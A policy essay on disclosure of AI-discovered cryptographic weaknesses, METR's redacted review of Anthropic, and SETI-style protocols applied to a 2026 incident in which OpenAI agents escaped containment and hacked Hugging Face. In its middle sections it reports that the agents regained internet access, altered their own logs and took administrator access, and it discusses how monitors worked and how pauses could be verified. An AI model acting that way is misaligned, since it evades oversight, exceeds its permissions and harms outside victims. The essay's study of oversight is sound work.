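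Google DeepMind's November results concerned 1024-bit RSA encryption keys, which some people still use but should have replaced. An RSA key contains the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can find the primes can break the encryption. In a 1024-bit key, that product has about 309 digits. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that AI agents working with human experts found a cheaper way to factor these keys and a cheaper way to forge signatures made with them. Keys of 2048 bits or more remained secure.

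*Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки* ("Four billion queries for a single forgery"; Antipov, 2026) describes an attack that would take about 46 days at a thousand queries a second. Antipov also reports a 3.5-fold cut in the computation needed, which brings the attack closer for a well-funded group but not for an ordinary thief. Advance warning would have achieved less here than for an ordinary software flaw, because the remedy, a longer key, had existed for years.

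### Two weeks of rumours

Anthropic was more cautious with its next result, which concerned the intended replacements for RSA. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA, so NIST has approved new "post-quantum" standards, several of which use lattices. On 16 November Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers a new quantum attack on lattices of this kind. It published its papers on 30 November.

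The same day, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, to which those cryptographers belong, published *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It concludes that the attack needs a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already impractical. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of two of the standards. The group advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards and to use designs they can replace quickly.

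Independent experts had checked the result before it came out, but the secret had partly leaked. *Nature* speculated about a breakthrough on 26 November. That weekend an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the group's website, which promised a statement. Elon Musk said he had heard that a laboratory might have cracked RSA-2048, the version in common use. On Monday Germany's federal information security office announced that it was reviewing that claim (Tangermann, 2026, *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*). In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) notes the irony that people took the existence of a group meant to give calm advice as evidence of a catastrophe.

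Knodel wrote on 3 December that "we are largely fine" and blamed the fuss on hype. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. They had already told the US government. The rumours about RSA-2048 may still have been wrong, but Knodel judged them without knowing about the laboratories' findings.

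Others had already noticed a gap in what OpenAI published. On 22 October Birch drew attention to a blog post in which the writer asked why OpenAI's list of 376 new mathematical papers contained no cryptography. Wright and colleagues similarly expected astronomers to notice a gap in routinely published data. When a developer that normally publishes nearly everything stops doing so, outsiders can infer that it is withholding something.

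### Announcing a weakness without the method

Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. But they recommend moving to post-quantum standards, which replace RSA and elliptic-curve encryption, so the weaknesses are presumably in one or both of those.

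The cryptographer Yu Yu, quoted by Tangermann, had recommended much the same policy for a practical attack, in which a company announces that the attack exists, withholds the details, and gives people time to switch. This can work better than full publication or silence. Suppose, for example, that everyone needs three years to replace a weak cipher, and that attackers would find the method in two years without help, or in 18 months if they knew it existed.

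| What the finder does | When attackers can use the flaw | When everyone has switched | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes everything | Now | In 3 years | 3 years |
| Says nothing until an attack happens | In 2 years | In 5 years | 3 years |
| Announces only that the flaw exists | In 18 months | In 3 years | 18 months |

In this example, silence only postpones the three years of exposure, while announcing the flaw halves them. The advantage disappears if the announcement reveals enough for attackers to find the method at once, or if people ignore a warning they can't check. Switching also doesn't protect messages that somebody has already recorded and will decrypt later.

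On 2 December, the US National Security Agency also urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography (Shao, *Days after Anthropic’s cryptography breakthrough*, 2026). Eight technology companies supported the government's guidance the same day in their *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

Outsiders can't check the mathematics, but they can see that both companies have brought forward the switch of their own systems, from several years away to the first half of 2027. Doing this is expensive and disruptive, so it is better evidence that they take the weaknesses seriously than any statement would be. It also suggests that a threat which is "not immediate" could still be fairly near.

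Telling the government first differs from telling a software maker, because the government may have a use for the flaw. A maker wants the flaw repaired, whereas the NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. The companies don't mention telling any other government. Germany's office was still examining rumours on 30 November, when American officials probably already knew the facts. However, the NSA's public call to switch will make the flaw less useful to the agency, which is some evidence that it put defence first.

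### The evidence missing from METR's report

There is no fix for the acceleration of AI research, so Anthropic could not justify secrecy about it by saying that a fix was under way. It let METR study its internal data, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Their agreement allowed Anthropic to remove anything that was not already public. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

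Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If a race between developers is dangerous, as Anthropic's chief executive has argued, this information is a hazard. It is also a trade secret. Anthropic would make the same deletions for either reason, so outsiders can't tell how much each one counted.

The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it. If all the evidence had supported the same conclusion, a summary might have been enough. But another expert might have estimated a speed-up of 1.5 instead of 2 from the same data, which would have put Anthropic below its own threshold.

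| Case in 2026 | What the public got | What stayed private | Who outside the company could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | A description, the repaired flaws, hashes of others | The model and the unrepaired flaws | Partners and software maintainers |
| HAWK, July | The method and code | None of the technical details | Anyone |
| OpenAI's refutation, October | The manuscript and Lean proof | The AI system that found it | Anyone |
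| Research speed-up, November | METR's conclusions and some measurements | Most of the most informative evidence | METR |
| Attack on lattices, November | The papers | Everything, for two weeks | Several cryptographers, then anyone |
| Weaknesses in current encryption, December | The fact that they exist | The methods and exact dates | The US government |

Secrecy also gives an advantage to whoever keeps the secret. Anthropic withholds research methods that its rivals might copy, and anyone who knows a weakness in current encryption may be able to turn it into an attack on people who still use it. The developer that decides what is too dangerous to publish is therefore often the one that gains most from withholding it.

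Anthropic could easily reduce one drawback of the redactions by publishing a hash of METR's full report, as it did for the unrepaired flaws. Anyone who later obtained the full text could use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered it, but the hash would not help people who need to judge the evidence now.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business committee, asked for the unredacted version of METR's report on AI research and development at Anthropic. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter on 4 December (White, 2026). White conceded that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

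Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne accepted that there was a case for keeping the material from the public but argued that it could still be shown privately to a committee with a duty to scrutinise AI. The request weakens Anthropic's argument considerably, because a parliamentary committee has no AI models to improve, so the information could speed up other developers only if somebody leaked it. Anthropic took that risk when it gave METR access, though a committee of politicians might be more likely to leak it.

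## What carries over from SETI to AI and what does not

Byrne and Anthropic disagree about who outside a company should see the evidence it holds. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank in Washington, proposed a permanent body modelled on SETI to collect such evidence.

### An institute to look for AGI

In *Policymakers Should Use the SETI Model to Prepare for AI Doomsday Scenarios*, Castro called for a Search for Artificial General Intelligence (SAGI) Institute. Its staff would seek agreement on the signs of AGI, how to test for it, and what researchers should do if they found it. Developers could voluntarily report their results, and whistleblowers could report anyone who hid theirs. Castro hoped that even rivals such as the United States and China could cooperate on detection.

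Castro's article is undated but was probably written around the end of 2023. It responds to a proposal for an international panel on AI safety that ITIF's *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) dates to November 2023, and it describes 1984 as nearly four decades ago.

A few months earlier, after AI leaders signed a one-sentence warning about extinction, Castro's think-tank colleague Omaar (2023) argued in *Preparing for an AI Apocalypse* that preparing for an AI catastrophe was as preposterous as preparing for an alien invasion. Castro kept the comparison but pointed out that scientists had prepared for aliens, and that the risk of an invasion had not paralysed policy on radio or space exploration.

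His case rests on the premise that both dangers are "hypothetical, unprovable, and potentially catastrophic". He objected to managing AGI before anyone knew whether it was possible, and wrote that the models of the day were not the ones people feared. That view was defensible in 2023 but no longer is. SETI still has no confirmed signal, while AI has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and has broken into companies that nobody told it to attack. Human extinction from AI remains hypothetical, so part of the comparison still holds. But policymakers can no longer wait to find dangerous AI before deciding how to manage it.

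Castro's proposals for shared tests, a clearinghouse for results and a channel for whistleblowers all still apply, because none of them depends on AGI being far off. Shared tests are more useful now than when he wrote, since three leading developers define automated AI research in three different ways. But his choice of AGI as the only target is now too narrow. An institute that looked only for AGI might have recorded the attack on Hugging Face as a negative result. Voluntary reporting also looks too weak now that developers have so much to lose by reporting.

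Edmon Begoli and Amir Sadovnik, two AI researchers, made a similar proposal in *3 Ways to Keep AI on Our Side* (Schneier, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). They would start by defining terms, because AI researchers disagree about what both "general" and "intelligence" mean, while SETI researchers know they are looking for a narrowband signal. They also want new tests, because a machine might do very well on an IQ test and still fail at much simpler tasks. They admit that the analogy has limits, since people will make AGI and will probably see it emerge over years, while contact with aliens could be sudden.

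### The eight principles and the Hugging Face attack

Neither proposal describes in much detail what a protocol for AI should contain. One way to find out is to apply the 2026 Declaration of the International Academy of Astronautics to the attack on Hugging Face, with dangerous behaviour by an AI agent in place of a technosignature.

| Principle | Verdict for AI |
|---|---|
| 1. Check the candidate | Usable if changed |
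| 2. Communicate openly and correct mistakes | Usable as it stands |
| 3. Report a confirmed discovery | Usable if changed |
| 4. Preserve and share the data | Usable if changed |
| 5. Protect the evidence and the frequency | Evidence: usable as it stands. Frequency: without an object |
| 6. Maintain an advisory subcommittee | Usable if changed |
| 7. Send no reply before consultation | Without an object |
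| 8. Follow the law and ethical standards | Usable as it stands |

Principle 1 allows for a lengthy check. Astronomers have time for one because a signal does nothing while they study it, but OpenAI's staff were looking into agents that were still running. For AI, the rule should be to stop the activity first and then investigate. The request for several organisations to take part can carry over unchanged. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation. The researchers would examine how the behaviour arose from the model's training.

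Principle 2 protects researchers who report their work. Under it, institutions should also label speculation and correct mistakes. OpenAI's first explanation of its agents' motives was incomplete, so labeling it as speculation would have helped. The principle also lets researchers keep their checks private until they have confirmed a discovery, which does no harm if another rule requires developers to warn the victims.

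Such a warning belongs in Principle 3, which covers informing the public, scientists and the UN Secretary-General. In AI, the people under attack should hear first, and then a regulator. The principle also lets discoverers make the first public announcement. In this attack, the discoverer was Hugging Face, which went public before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. An AI version should state that a victim never has to wait for the developer before going public. AI has no equivalent of the report to the UN, but it has an international register of incidents. The register's entry on the attack is the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). Its summary is AI-generated and carries a notice that it should not be treated as the OECD's official view. The entry helps people find the incident but does not replace a report from the developer.

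Under Principle 4, discoverers keep all their data in at least two places and make them available to other scientists. When OpenAI's security team rebuilt the crashed service in July, it also cleared the agents' message board before the people in charge understood what the board was. The team should have copied it first. But unlike an old radio recording, evidence left in an AI system can be used to attack that system. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another internal model found key material left over from earlier agents' activity and used it to give itself administrator access. Investigators of an AI incident should therefore copy the records to a place that no agent can reach, clean the working systems, and share details only with people they trust until the victims have made repairs.

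The tamper-proof records called for in Principle 5 suit AI even better than SETI, because OpenAI's agents altered the logs of their own actions, which a distant transmitter could not do. The protocols' protection of the signal's frequency does not carry over, since AI has no equivalent frequency.

Under Principle 6, a subcommittee would advise after a confirmed detection. OpenAI similarly brought in METR and Redwood Research after the attack, and had to decide then what the two groups could see. A permanent AI body would need access guaranteed before an incident and enough paid staff to start work the same day. It would also need lasting support, because the Academy's earlier post-detection group seems to have lapsed before the 2026 Declaration provided for a new one.

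Principle 7 has nothing to apply to because nobody had to decide whether to answer the agents. It is meant to stop one party from taking an irreversible step on everyone's behalf, and its closest AI equivalent is a halt in development. Principle 8 applies to AI unchanged but adds little to what the law already requires of AI companies.

### Where the two situations differ

Most of these changes follow from a few differences between a message from space and an AI system. Astronomers cannot influence a distant sender, so most of their rules begin with a discovery. Developers build their systems and can test them beforehand. This weakens Principle 1, which starts too late because it applies only after somebody has noticed something strange. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise its surroundings during the same hacking test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold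 when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public version of ChatGPT. OpenAI could have made that comparison before the attack.

*X-Risks and S-Risks From Alien Invasion* (2025) calls the analogy between AI and aliens flawed because people will have chances to shape AI that they would never have with an alien civilization. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the odds of disaster from AI depend on the choices of developers and of the societies that govern them, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. The dice comparison fits Turchin's alien message better, because its senders decided long ago what it would do.

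The critics are right that AI is much more open to influence, but influence can have unintended results. OpenAI found that one of its training runs had rewarded agents for probing the limits of their environment, which may have made the model behind the attack more likely to probe its own. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues point out that an automated process sets the billions of numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and that nobody can adjust them by hand to give it a particular goal. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. Developers may therefore build something they don't understand, although AI is still more controllable than an alien would be.

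Unlike a confirmed signal, which would have a date, AI improves gradually. This weakens Principle 3 as a model for AI, since a duty to announce a discovery has to begin at a particular moment. Even researchers with access to Anthropic's internal data couldn't say for certain whether its progress had doubled. Reports at fixed intervals avoid the problem because they are due whether or not anyone thinks a threshold has been crossed.

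*Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026), a commentary from the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center, separates failures to detect a danger from failures to act on it. One example of a detection failure is the Morris worm, a program that halted about a tenth of the early internet within 24 hours in 1988, when no agency was watching for such an event. An example of a failure to act is the gene-edited babies that a Chinese scientist announced in 2018. Researchers had agreed that nobody should take that step yet, but no binding rule stopped him. The commentary is partly about whether AI might become conscious, but consciousness would be a poor trigger for a safety rule because an AI agent can break into a company's computers whether or not it feels anything.

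The attack on Hugging Face doesn't fit neatly into either category. An OpenAI team saw the agents' messages in late May, so somebody had detected the problem, but the people who led the response in July didn't know what it meant. A protocol should therefore specify who must be told about an anomaly as well as who looks for one.

AI developers also have much less time to respond. A reply to Luyten's Star, one of our nearest neighbours, would take 12 years to arrive. The agents that attacked Hugging Face carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Even 20,000 actions in 48 hours would be about one every nine seconds. Peer review and consultation through the UN, which Principles 3 and 7 require, are far too slow for the first response, although developers could wait for either before restarting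 the work. Developers can act quickly enough on a promise made in advance if staff or software can carry it out without asking permission. OpenAI eventually wants the most serious alerts to shut down the activity automatically.

Holding back also costs developers far more than it costs astronomers, which weakens the kind of restraint set out in Principle 7. An observatory that doesn't reply to a signal loses no income. OpenAI paused one stage of training for two weeks, and estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) put the computing cost of the investigation at $4 million to $15 million. Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). So developers will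 accept delays of several weeks, but this is little evidence that they would accept a delay of a year.

SETI has few search groups, and none goes out of business if another finds a signal first, whereas AI companies have many competitors. In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that experts think a company slowing down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals.

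Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each lab does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if they stopped together. This differs from the unilateralist's curse, in which everyone wants the same outcome and the most optimistic person misjudges how to get it. Sharing evidence can correct a misjudgement, but a developer that agrees about the danger still loses by stopping alone. Competition therefore weakens the consultation norm. It also weakens the openness in Principle 4, since rivals can copy what a developer publishes.

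The last difference is who can check the evidence. Any suitable observatory can look at a persistent signal, but an AI company controls access to its own records. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on evidence that was not public. OpenAI likewise limited its outside reviewers to the week of the attack. Such restrictions weaken the independent confirmation that Principle 1 calls for, even though AI behaviour can be easier to reproduce than a radio signal. Nobody could make BLC1 appear again, but anyone the company allows to use a model and its test environment can repeat a test a thousand times.

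### An attacker that knows our computers

Leech's calculation was reassuring because an alien sender would know nothing specific about our computers and would never learn how an attempt had gone. Neither premise holds for AI. Developers train models on huge amounts of human code and technical writing, which cover our programming languages and common mistakes. An agent gets the result of each step almost at once and can adjust the next one. OpenAI's agents passed results to one another, so one could continue where another had stopped.

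Leech's aliens would have to transmit blindly for about 80 million years to try everything. OpenAI's agents regained internet access on 8 July and were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. The agents had a different task and started with working tools, advantages that Leech's aliens lack, so his result offers no reassurance about AI. Leech considered Carrigan's quarantine almost certainly unnecessary for radio signals, but it is a sensible precaution for AI agents.

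The senders in Turchin's scenario would have to persuade people to run an AI system, but companies already run AI systems and give them access to the internet because doing so is useful.

The same familiarity helps overseers. Today's models write out much of their reasoning in human language, which an alien program would not do. OpenAI's monitors flagged the relevant behaviour very effectively when the company tested them on records of the attack. But a model's written reasoning can be mistaken, as Claude's was when it insisted that real systems were simulated, so monitors also need to check what the model does.

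### Halting until others have been consulted

SETI's rule against replying only requires people to keep doing nothing. They give up little by staying silent, so the rule can stay in force indefinitely while the UN works out how to consult. A halt in AI development would require people to stop doing something profitable, and it would probably collapse without an end date or an agreed test for resuming.

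Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out such a procedure in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), before most developers had published capability thresholds. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain research, and other developers would pause related work once they heard about it. They would resume only after analysing the ability, taking precautions and meeting agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett considered four versions: voluntary pauses under public pressure, an agreement among developers, a single auditor for several companies, and a legal requirement.

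Part of this happened in July 2026 without any agreement, when Anthropic paused its own hacking tests after OpenAI's announcement. But Anthropic learned of the danger only when the public did, and it did not pause the training of new models.

OpenAI's decision in August to slow work on its Astra model was a more substantial halt, but it involved little consultation. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Governments can also impose halts. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models. Those restrictions limited who could use finished models, so they didn't stop the companies from developing better ones.

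Alaga and Schuett identified competition law as a particular obstacle. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that limit "technical development", with exceptions for some that benefit consumers. A company that pauses by its own decision or because the law requires it is fairly safe. An agreement among developers, with or without a shared auditor, carries the greatest legal risk, but it is also the kind of arrangement they could set up without waiting for a legislature. A government could remove much of the risk by granting an exemption or ordering the pause itself.

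In June, Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause development together (Quartz, 2026). In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a possible trigger based on pretraining loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains the idea. Pretraining loss measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of its training. Each developer would adopt common limits on loss and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Because each would adopt the limits individually, the plan might raise fewer problems under competition law. A developer can also measure loss much more exactly than the pace of its research. But loss doesn't reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a model could become much better at hacking without crossing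 the limit.

Scher and colleagues propose a much stricter halt in MIRI's draft agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence until it was safe to continue, which might take decades. The agreement would ban training runs that used more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. California's reporting law applies only above 10²⁶, a hundred times the threshold for the proposed ban. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, already used about four times that threshold for a ban.

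SETI's rule against replying has no inspectors, but the proposed AI agreement would need many. Coalition members would have to locate existing AI chips, track new ones and check how people used them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

If each chip performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that limit of 16 chips would allow about 8 × 10¹⁵.

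| Training run | Time needed on 16 chips |
|---|---|
| 10²² operations, where monitoring begins | About two weeks |
| 10²⁴ operations, where the ban begins | About four years |

A small hidden cluster would be nearly useless for a banned run but could easily complete one that required approval. Someone could also divide the work among several hidden clusters, though coordinating them would slow the work and there would be more to find.

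An analyst quoted in The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude* objects that tracking computing and research around the world is far harder than monitoring nuclear facilities. MIRI answers that training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a small number of suppliers. This addresses chips well but research less well, because better methods get more ability out of the same number of operations, and a fixed limit on operations would therefore permit more capable models every year. For that reason the draft would also ban some research on AI methods, though inspectors would find such research much harder to locate than a data centre.

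Scher and colleagues acknowledge that new methods could make the agreement less effective and that governments lack the political will to adopt it. They also acknowledge that it would give up useful AI and the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and create some opportunities for authoritarian control. They accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative could be extinction. A reader who thinks extinction is much less likely than the 10% they use as an example could reasonably reject the agreement.

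Their critics have some historical support. The GW commentary cites the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the terms and had its own bomb by 1949. Governments understood the danger from the start but didn't trust one another enough to act on it. MIRI's draft therefore relies on verification, but the two leading powers would first have to agree to let each other verify compliance.

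Even people who want to slow AI down disagree about whether to halt it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that AI has great benefits. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China kept racing, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

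The disagreement is largely about how long it will take to make superintelligent AI safe. Lifland expects it to take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause. The United States could pause alone, without consulting anyone, if six months were enough to solve the main safety problems, but if the work takes many years, a halt can succeed only with China's agreement.
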